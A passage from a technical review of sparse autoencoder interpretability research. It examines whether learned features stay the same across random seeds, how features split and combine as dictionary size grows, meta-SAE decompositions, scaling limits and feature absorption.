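| Matched pairs that pass | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) |
| Close matches that pass | 304 of 512 | 1,057 of 1,338 | 1,790 of 2,016 |

The limit of a quarter is arbitrary, but the results do not depend heavily on it. When Li doubled it to a half, the share of passing pairs rose only to 16% at layer 6 of DINOv2 and to 75% at layer 11. A limit of a tenth lowered the shares to 8% and 61%.

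Almost no pairs pass by accident. In one control, Li matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In another, Li trained SAEs on random noise with the same overall spread as the real activations, and one pair in 5,120 passed. When Li swapped partners among the trained features, no pair passed in 4,608 attempts. Li also copied the trained SAEs, keeping every decoder direction but reassigning the encoder rows to different entries. Each feature and its copy therefore had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

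The last row of the table covers pairs whose encoder rows and decoder directions both have cosines above 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's strict test. Every pair that had the same effect comes from this group, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the group's 512 pairs (41%) did not have the same effect. The failure rates in the other two settings were 21% and 11%. The strict test therefore removes many false matches but still overstates how many features are interchangeable.

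A much higher threshold predicts well which pairs pass. Using a separate set of SAEs, Li fitted a rule that requires a cosine of at least 0.96 between the decoder directions and 0.71 between the encoder rows. The rule was wrong about at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting, usually because it rejected a pair that passes. At layer 6 of DINOv2, only 4 of the 255 pairs it accepted failed.

Checking whether the layer error is at most 0.25 was even more accurate, with mistakes on at most 1.3% of pairs. It also takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the later layers. But one pair with a layer error of 0.18 had an output error of 0.45, and the difference persisted on new images, so later layers can evidently amplify a small mismatch.

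Li also checked whether several features in the second SAE could together replace one feature in the first. One method combined as many as eight features at full strength, and another fitted a weight for every feature in the dictionary. The second method raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs that were not close matches, and the second method made at most 11 more of these pass.

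These failures are evidence against the simple explanation that the second SAE split the first SAE's feature into narrower ones, because adding the narrower features together should then work as a replacement. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the two runs learned different axes for the same region of activation space, because the amount needed from each replacement feature would then change from input to input, which fixed weights can't provide.

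The low pass rate at layer 6 of DINOv2 may partly reflect a dictionary that is barely sparse. With 552 features active on an average patch and only 768 numbers in each activation, the spark condition cannot hold, so the theory gives no reason to expect different runs to agree. The amount of data may also matter. Each SAE trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million activations for DINOv2, and used each activation about 80 times. The main GPT-2 experiments on seed dependence used a billion activations.

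### Evidence from language models

Matched features may have more or less in common in image encoders than in language models, and the closest tests on language models address slightly different questions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes the benchmark closest to Li's design, an anonymous submission under review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), but gives none of its results. The benchmark compares several ways of matching features across seeds, including cosine matching and optimal transport, which can spread one feature's match over several others. It judges the matches by the effects of ablation and of substituting one feature for another. Cao, Do and Thai also replaced features with their matches in a language model, as Li notes, but they matched features between layers rather than seeds.

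Some apparent disagreement between dictionaries comes from how researchers measure it. A feature can fire on thousands of tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect of removing it at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token often differs between matched features in two dictionaries. In comparisons between two SAEs that Google released for the same model, 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in effects looked like disagreement between the dictionaries. Both figures fell to nearly zero when Noël measured the effects at the same token in every dictionary.

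This is compatible with Li's low pass rates. Li's test adds up changes over whole images, so it counts differences in where the features fire, while Noël's correction removes the effect of firing on different tokens. Two matched features could have almost the same effect at any given token but fire on different tokens.

Features that respond to the same thing can also differ in how much the network depends on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied 3.9 million features that each fire on a single vocabulary item, which leaves little doubt about what they respond to. Removing such a feature lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions, but the effect depended strongly on the SAE family. In the LlamaScope collection, the token's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor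 of two of its original value 96% to 98% of the time, so other parts of the activation could apparently replace the feature. Features from Gemma Scope and from BatchTopK SAEs were harder to replace. These families differ in training method as well as seed, so the result does not show the effect of the seed alone.

### Good reconstruction from different features

Two dictionaries can perform equally well overall while containing different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction quality approached that of the larger run early. One score measures how well a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 1 means nothing is lost, and 0 means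 the reconstructions are no better than replacing the activations with zeros. A ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million.

The individual features took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues matched encoder rows and decoder directions separately, as Paulo and Belrose had done. The table shows how often, in Gemma 2 2B, the two matchings gave a feature the same partner in the 500-million-token dictionary, and how often both cosines were also above 0.7.

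| Design | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Agreement on a feature's partner is weak evidence by itself that the two respond to the same thing. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average above 0.8, the features had nearly identical descriptions, since both responded to comparative words such as those that come before "than".

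The high rates of agreement on partners may also come from shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the features have the same position in both dictionaries (entries 2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely if the two SAEs had started from independent random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. If so, dictionaries trained from different seeds on these amounts of data could share even fewer features than the table suggests.

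It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more varied data. Ghosh and colleagues say the number of training steps was fixed, but also that each SAE used every selected activation only once. The SAEs with less data may therefore have received fewer updates, and Liu found that agreement between seeds can keep rising for a long time when training repeats the same data.

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish between statistical consistency and identifiability to explain why good reconstruction does not guarantee that SAEs learn the same features. An SAE learns from a sample of the activations a network could produce. Statistical consistency means that, as the sample grows, the loss on it approaches the loss over all possible activations, for every candidate dictionary at once. Identifiability means that only one dictionary minimizes the loss over all possible activations.

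Their theorem compares an SAE trained on all the data with one trained on a fixed random fraction of it. As the data grow, the encoder and decoder directions of the two SAEs become the same, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Both SAEs have the same design and minimise the same loss.
2. The loss on each sample approaches the full loss (statistical consistency).
3. Training gets close to the lowest loss that the sample allows.
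4. All the dictionaries that minimise the full loss have the same features (identifiability).

More data helps with the second condition but cannot make the fourth hold. If two different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, a larger sample only lets us measure the tie more precisely. The rise from 2% to 29% does not show that the fourth condition holds for Gemma either, because two SAEs that started from the same weights could become more alike as both approached the same one of several equally good dictionaries.

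*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* supports Liu's finding that reconstruction settles before decoder directions agree across seeds. It also reports that longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement in when the features fired and what they did lagged behind. If that order is typical, dictionaries with matching directions may need more training before their features become interchangeable. This would also help explain why some close matches fail Li's test.

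### A physics network with unstable entries

*PhysSAE* seems to be a counterexample, in which features have stable effects despite differing between runs. It studies physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve a differential equation with a loss that penalizes violations of it. The paper trains three networks on each of six equations, and three SAEs on each network. Dictionaries from different SAE seeds had little in common. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, and only 1.5% of the entries had a match above 0.7.

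*PhysSAE* identified the dictionary entry whose activation most closely followed each of several physical quantities, such as the height of a travelling wave. It then removed each entry and measured the smallest share of points in space and time that contained 80% of the resulting change. This share averaged 32%, compared with 59% for directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that does not aim for sparsity. The paper concludes that this localisation is a property of the network, not of any particular dictionary.

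The experiments do not test that conclusion directly. The interventions use only the first of the three SAEs trained on each network, so the repeated measurements vary the network's seed but not the SAE's. The paper reports a spread across network seeds of below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites shows spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because that table also includes differences between physical quantities.

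Localisation would probably survive a change of SAE seed. In these networks, the output is a linear function of the layer that the SAE reads, so removing an entry changes the output at each point by the entry's activation there times a constant. The effect is localised whenever the activation is, and the sparsity penalty encourages localised activations in every entry. Two dictionaries with no directions in common could therefore show equally localised effects, so stable localisation would not mean that both had found the same physical feature.

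### Which uses survive a change of dictionary

Uses that treat a dictionary as a whole usually still work after retraining. A new SAE can reconstruct activations about as well as the old one, and many of their differences may matter little on average, since masking unstable features in GPT-2 did little harm. Researchers can also search each new dictionary for the feature that best detects a concept. When Ghosh and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed close to that of the 500-million-token SAE even with small amounts of data. But their results on two benchmark tasks, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, are weak evidence about stability, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found both measures unreliable at their standard settings.

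Some comparisons between networks also hold across seeds. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines language models with some of their weights removed. Fewer than 4% of features had a unique close match across seeds, but pruning changed the match rate in much the same way for every pair of seeds. In Gemma 3, for example, the rate fell from 2.7% to 2.1% after one pruning method removed 60% of the weights. A researcher could therefore draw the same conclusion about the effect of pruning from different dictionaries, even though their features were mostly different.

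Steering, which adds a feature's direction to an activation to change the network's behaviour, is less sensitive to retraining than ablation. It uses only the decoder direction and a strength the researcher sets, so it doesn't matter if two features with nearly the same direction fire on different inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how much an entry's performance at steering can differ from its performance at detection, even within a single dictionary. In a toy network, Bal matched planted features to SAE entries by absolute cosine. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched entries never fired when their feature was present, and in a poor one, 17 never did.

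In some of these cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, and a single entry matched both but fired for only one. Removing the entry did not affect the other feature, but adding the entry's direction with the correct sign still controlled that feature. Bal found one such silent match among seven matches in GPT-2 small, and seven are too few to estimate how common silent matches are.

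Claims about what an individual entry detects do not automatically hold after retraining. Labels, alarms that go off when an entry fires, explanations that list the active entries, and the effects of removing an entry all depend on the encoder as well as the decoder. Researchers would have to repeat the work or test each match before carrying a result over. Li suggests screening the pairs with the cosine rule and the layer error, and running the full output test only where the two disagree. In the three vision settings, that would require testing 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs and would leave 13 to 27 wrong predictions among the rest. Even with perfect screening, many features would have no substitute, because only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled features in those settings had a match that passed the output test in all four of the other SAEs.

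## Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers usually change a dictionary's size to reconstruct activations better, but this also changes which features it contains. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers studied a one-layer language model and observed an effect they named "feature splitting". A dictionary of 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 entries had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. In 2024, researchers found that a large dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked altogether.

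If a larger dictionary only splits the features of a smaller one, the smaller one captures the same information in less detail, but if the larger one also adds new ones, the smaller one misses some features entirely. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to measure how much splitting and adding occurs.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

They trained eight ReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as large as the one before. The prediction score in the table is the measure Ghosh and colleagues used, and a perfect score is 1.

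| Dictionary size | Active features (L0) | Reconstruction error | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The first doubling of the dictionary size lowered the error by 18%, and the last lowered it by only about 5%. But all eight SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, and the largest may have needed more.

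Stitching takes one feature from the larger SAE, with its encoder row and its decoder direction, and adds its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction:

new reconstruction = x̂_small(x) + fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

The method also blends the constant offsets of the two SAEs, but these were almost identical. If adding a feature lowers the error, the smaller SAE was missing something that the new feature supplies. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, which is now included twice. Suppose an activation extends 1 unit along some direction and the smaller SAE reconstructs 0.9 of it. Adding a feature that contributes another 0.9 brings the total to 1.8 and raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.64.

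There are far too many combinations of features to test them all this way, so Leask and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They compared the effect of adding each feature with its highest cosine to any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, features with a cosine below about 0.7 mostly lowered the error, and features above it mostly raised it. They call the features below the threshold novel and those above it reconstruction features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart above 0.7 in the dictionary half its size. An earlier post by the same lead authors, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the full count:

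| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

A low cosine is therefore a very good sign that a feature adds information, but a high one is only a fair sign that it doesn't, since nearly a third of the features with a close counterpart still improved the smaller SAE. The threshold also depends on the dictionaries. It is 0.7 for GPT-2, a choice Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, and 0.4 for Gemma, so a feature with a cosine of 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction feature in Gemma.

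One of the novel features fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-entry dictionary respond to "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to words about protection and privacy. None of them has a cosine similarity above 0.36 with it. Both SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately when this feature is active, but the error rises by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The pattern was similar on average across all 657 novel features.

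Leask and colleagues checked whether these novel features were due to the random seed by comparing SAEs of the same size, and 94% of the features had a counterpart above 0.7. Only 6% were unmatched, compared with 43% at double the size, so most of the novel features must come from the extra width. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, roughly half the reduction from training at the larger size.

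Reconstruction features have to be swapped in rather than added, because the smaller SAE already has similar features. Leask and colleagues linked a feature in one dictionary to a feature in the other whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold. For each connected group of links, they replaced the smaller SAE's features with the larger SAE's. Most individual swaps raised the error, but almost all lowered the number of active features. By adding the novel features and then making the swaps, they could gradually turn the 768-entry SAE into the 1,536-entry one, and continue in the same way up to 12,288 entries.

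This suggests that someone could build a single vocabulary by pooling dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann and Leask tried this by starting from the smallest SAE, going through the larger ones in order, and adding every feature whose cosine similarity with everything collected so far was below 0.7. After they retrained the decoder, a pooled SAE with about 40,000 features reconstructed activations better than the ordinary one with 98,304. But it also used many more features at once, which improves reconstruction in any SAE. A pooled SAE with 10,485 features had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Lower error alone therefore doesn't show that the pooled list is a better vocabulary, though it may be, since its features fire on exactly the same inputs as before.

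Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. It does not indicate a size at which they become complete, and much larger dictionaries also lack features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million entries. A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, it could identify New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State.

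### Why a larger dictionary learns blue squares

In some of the connected groups, a feature in the larger dictionary lay close to several features in the smaller one, as if it combined them rather than splitting one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one.

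The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine colour-shape combinations than with the six separate features, because one entry that points straight at an activation adds less to the penalty than two perpendicular ones, as Dorrell showed. If colour and shape have perpendicular directions and each is present at strength 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with the six features and 1.41λ with the nine combinations. If the penalty instead counted active features, the gap would be wider, at 2 for the six and 1 for the nine. Both dictionaries can rebuild the activation, so an SAE with enough room lowers its loss by learning the nine combinations, even though the network represents six features.

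A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its limit on active features creates a similar pressure. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct a lone blue square perfectly, but the six-feature dictionary uses both of its active features to do so. The nine-feature dictionary uses only one, so it can use the other for anything else in the activation.

Combinations also multiply quickly. Four properties with ten values each need only 40 separate features, but they have 10,000 combinations. A dictionary that held all 10,000 would halve the L1 penalty on each input, from 4λ to 2λ. The problem grows with width because a small dictionary has room for few combinations, and each doubling makes room for more of the common ones.

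Dorrell also derives a test for when splitting can stop. In the notation used here, another entry can lower the loss of an L1-trained dictionary as long as some activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. In the coloured-shapes example, the L1 penalty makes each active feature too weak by λ/2. The six-feature dictionary therefore falls short by λ/2 in two perpendicular directions, for a total error of 0.71λ, so more entries would help. The nine-feature dictionary falls short by λ/2 in one direction, which is exactly the limit, so a tenth entry would not lower the loss.

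If the data lie along a few exact directions, splitting can end early. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 entries on points arranged in a cross, and only four entries stayed in use, one for each arm. Language model activations vary far more, so splitting ends only at a much larger dictionary size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case in which 1,000 random directions have a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two. With so many directions, one presumably lies close to almost any activation. A dictionary can therefore achieve a low loss without learning anything about the structure of the data.

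### Taking Einstein apart

If the features of a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to break them up. Leask and colleagues did this with what they call a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and about four entries were active for each direction.

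The feature for Albert Einstein broke up into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke up into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A feature for rugby included entries for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R.

To check these decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-SAE entries active on one feature and asked it to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, and replacing each direction with the nearest one from that SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large dictionaries are often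 compositions of features that a smaller dictionary would learn, rather than atomic units.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which supports part of this conclusion. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of an unrelated direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so features in the large dictionary clearly have a lot in common. But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. A reconstruction that captures 55% of a direction's squared length has a cosine of about 0.74 with it, barely above the cutoff below which Leask and colleagues would call a feature novel.

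The 45% that the meta-SAE leaves out may matter most, because it could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. A network might also store Einstein as a single indivisible feature and place it near the directions for science and Germany because they all make similar next words more likely. The meta-SAE would then find the same decomposition, even though those directions would be nearby features rather than components of the Einstein feature.

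The multiple-choice test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the four wrong answers were random features. Someone who knows only that the answer involves science and Germany will usually pick Einstein over a feature for closing brackets. The test would be much harder if the wrong answers were four other physicists. A more direct test would be to replace the Einstein direction with its reconstruction from the meta-SAE and see whether steering with the reconstruction still makes the network talk about Einstein in particular.

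A network might also need dedicated directions for some combinations. Anthropic's researchers suggested a reason in 2023, when they found separate features for the word "the" in physics and in mathematics. If a network represented "the" and "physics" only separately, it could raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, and add the two effects. With a dedicated direction, it could better predict which nouns follow "the" specifically in physics. The researchers suspected that the network does this to some extent, although the sparsity penalty would produce such features even if it did not.

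So the decompositions show that many features in a wide dictionary share interpretable parts with others, but not that the network computes with those parts, which a claim about atomic units would require. The coloured shapes show that a dictionary can contain combinations the network does not treat as units, but we don't know whether Einstein is one of them.

### What the extra entries go to

More recent experiments measure how much a larger dictionary helps on larger models. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 32 features active on each token. After 1.28 billion training activations, the SAE with about 16,000 dictionary entries explained 65.3% of the variance. Three successive doublings of the dictionary size raised this to 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0%. The curve they fitted levels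 off at 76%.

Wider dictionaries also needed more varied data. The smallest dictionary came within half a percentage point of its best result with 20 to 40 million distinct activations, repeated over the training run. The largest, with about 128,000 entries, needed 160 to 320 million to get that close. If the same holds for GPT-2, Leask and colleagues' 300 million tokens could well have been too few for their widest dictionaries, and some features may have been missing because of too little training rather than too few entries.

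The gain from width also depends on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated the local dimension and curvature of the surface on which the activations lie. These two measures were better than layer depth at predicting how fast error fell as width increased. In tests on artificial surfaces, dimension controlled how fast error fell, and curvature controlled how much remained at the largest width. Most Gemma layers have SAEs at only two widths, so the evidence for an error floor that greater width cannot lower comes from the few layers with more.

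Zaher and colleagues call this floor a wall, and Koriagin and colleagues' 76% looks like another. Neither can be absolute because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited entries could reconstruct everything. These limits apply to SAEs with realistic widths and a fixed number of active features. When Koriagin and colleagues trained a different design that used about 100 features per token, it reached 76% with only 32,000 entries.

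None of these curves reveals what the new entries represent. If new entries go to concepts that the dictionary had missed, wider dictionaries become more complete. If they go to ever finer pieces of familiar concepts, a dictionary could grow enormously and still miss most of what the network represents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when each should happen. They treat training as a problem of dividing N entries among the network's underlying features so as to minimise

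total loss = Σᵢ pᵢ·Lᵢ(nᵢ), where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

Here pᵢ is how often underlying feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of entries it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature with that many entries. This assumes that each entry serves only one underlying feature and that the features don't interfere with each other. Neither assumption is quite true, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

If every underlying feature is either on or off, one entry represents it fully and a second is useless. The best SAE with N entries then gives one to each of the N most common features, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features represented. This fits Anthropic's observation that larger dictionaries have features for rarer concepts. Anthropic estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to have a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens.

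Some features may be manifolds, such as a ring. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of entries divided the circle into shorter arcs. A slight improvement on a common concept can reduce the average loss more than a new entry for a rare one, so the SAE with the lowest loss may keep dividing a common ring and leave the rare concept out.

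To see when this happens, they assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that frequencies drop off quickly. A small β means that extra entries keep helping a little for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

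features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the share of the dictionary that goes to new features shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off. An SAE with 100 million entries found just 3 million features, because the manifold took nearly all the rest.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, and they consider borrowing α from the exponents of language model scaling laws, which range from 0.07 to 0.34. With β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would find 9.6 times as many features if α were 0.07, but only 6 times as many if α were 0.34.

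They also tried to estimate α from how often the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs fire. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other, which they interpreted as an α of 0.5 to 0.7. However, the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), so these values seem to imply a negative α. In that case, there would be so many moderately common features that the number discovered would grow as fast as the dictionary. But learned features may differ in frequency from the underlying ones, so this is weak evidence either way.

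Michaud and colleagues got a more reassuring result with more realistic artificial data. On the circle and the hollow spheres, every point is the same distance from the centre. When the distance instead varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, the SAEs stopped dividing the surface and used about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Further entries brought no improvement.

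The encoder probably explains this. A ReLU entry fires when the activation's overlap with its template exceeds a fixed level. If all points lie at distance 1, a level of 0.9 confines the entry to directions within 26 degrees of its template. If distances vary, the entry can no longer pick out a short arc. It fires for a point at distance 2 that is 60 degrees away, because the overlap is 1.0, but not for a point at distance 0.5 in exactly the right direction. Dorrell's analysis assumes a perfect encoder, which doesn't have this problem, so splitting continues there. A TopK encoder might not have it either, because it ranks entries against each other and the entry closest in angle can win at any distance. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

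Entries that divide up one small surface should point in almost the same direction, which can be checked in real dictionaries. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few entries had a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 entries with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, every such neighbour had stopped firing. The worst case therefore doesn't seem to describe Gemma Scope, at least for simple low-dimensional shapes. In the image classifier Inception v1, a meaningful fraction of entries did have very close neighbours, although these may have been duplicates.

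*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tested whether feature counts also grow without limit, using small networks with 64 neurons trained on logic tasks that cap the number of meaningful features. The dictionary ranged from half the number of neurons to 16 times as many. With an L1 penalty strength of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a strength of 0.01 it kept growing. This is a little surprising, because in the coloured-shapes example the penalty rewards finer entries. The findings suggest that a count of learned features means little without the training settings, though the tasks were tiny and the result may not apply to language models.

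### Maps at different scales

Someone who wants to keep using SAEs can accept most of this and reply that dictionaries of different sizes describe the same network at different levels of detail, much as a road atlas and a street plan describe the same area. On this view, one feature for base64 is as correct as three, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one.

Some features split neatly into more specific ones as the dictionary grows. The 768-entry GPT-2 dictionary has a single feature for days of the week, while the 49,152-entry dictionary has separate features for individual days. Bussmann reported that the general feature lies close to the average of the specific ones, as expected if it summarises them. Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature likewise became two features and then eleven as Anthropic enlarged the dictionary.

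But in a taxonomy, each narrow category has to belong to exactly one broader category. Blue squares, for example, break this rule because they belong equally under blue things and under squares. In the GPT-2 comparison, 43% of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and some of the others had several. Anthropic's researchers also found in 2023 that features could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the links between them did not form a tree.

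A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post suggested testing whether a split is taxonomic by checking how often the narrow features fire together. If they hardly ever do, they are alternatives, like species, but if they often fire together in varying proportions, they are more like the red, green and blue that mix to make a colour, and it would be a mistake to call them kinds of the broader feature. Even the weekday features did not divide perfectly by day, since the larger dictionary also had features that fired on more than one day.

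If dictionary sizes are like map scales, none is the true one, so there is no canonical list of features and no reason to expect the features to be atomic. Leask and colleagues accept this and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. When they used the single best feature to classify texts in eight datasets, larger dictionaries did better on some and worse on others. In a shared vocabulary, a feature's name would have to include the size of its dictionary, just as a map states its scale. The field would also need tables linking the features in dictionaries of different sizes, and the connected groups from stitching could be a first draft.

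A wide dictionary may lose the general feature for base64, or keep one that doesn't fire on inputs covered by narrower features. This follows from the training objective, as in Dorrell's example of dogs and labradors, so a broad feature's absence from the dictionary isn't evidence that the network lacks it. Anyone who wants features at several levels of detail has to keep several dictionaries or train a nested one designed to include them all.

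Comparing dictionary size to the scale of a map assumes that two dictionaries of the same size would contain much the same features. Retraining experiments suggest that this is less true of wider dictionaries, which usually share a smaller fraction of their features across random seeds. Some features in a very wide dictionary are therefore specific to one training run, and a reader can't identify them from the dictionary's size.

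## When specific features absorb general ones

As a dictionary grows, one of its entries can keep its direction and label but fire on fewer inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature does not fire on certain inputs because a more specific feature fires there and also supplies the general feature's direction. For example, an entry for words that begin with S may fire on most such words but not on "short", because "short" has its own entry.

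### Why a gap lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four underlying features of length one, at right angles to each other. One feature, the parent, was present in 25% of the activations, and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features, the child, occur only with the parent. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. The parent's entry kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's entry now combined the directions of both features.

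To see why, we can write p for the parent's direction and c for the child's. When both are present, the activation is p + c, and the arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. One merged entry of length one, pointing along (p + c)/√2, replaces the two separate entries with no loss of accuracy and lowers the sum of activations from 2 to about 1.41. The reduction over the whole dataset is smaller because the child is rare, with the average sum for the two entries falling from 0.30 to 0.27 per activation.

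Training can reach this solution gradually. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues use a number δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

Parent's entry: encoder row p − δc, decoder direction p

Child's entry: encoder row c, decoder direction c + δp

When both features are present, the parent's entry fires at strength 1 − δ and the child's entry supplies the missing δp, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, and the sum of the activations then falls from 2 to 1. If we keep its length at one, as a standard ReLU SAE does, the sum is

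1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. Dorrell's analysis also predicts this result, since the two entries have become mutually exclusive categories, like "labrador" and "any other dog".

A limit on the number of active features has the same effect as the penalty. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 showed this effect in a toy model with 12 features.

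Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary and found that when both features had strength 1, the parent's entry fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its entry did not fire. The child's entry includes the parent in a fixed ratio, so the parent's own entry fires only to make up a shortfall. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child sometimes occurred without the parent.

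### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature with an undisputed definition, so they chose a word's first letter. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from the activations.

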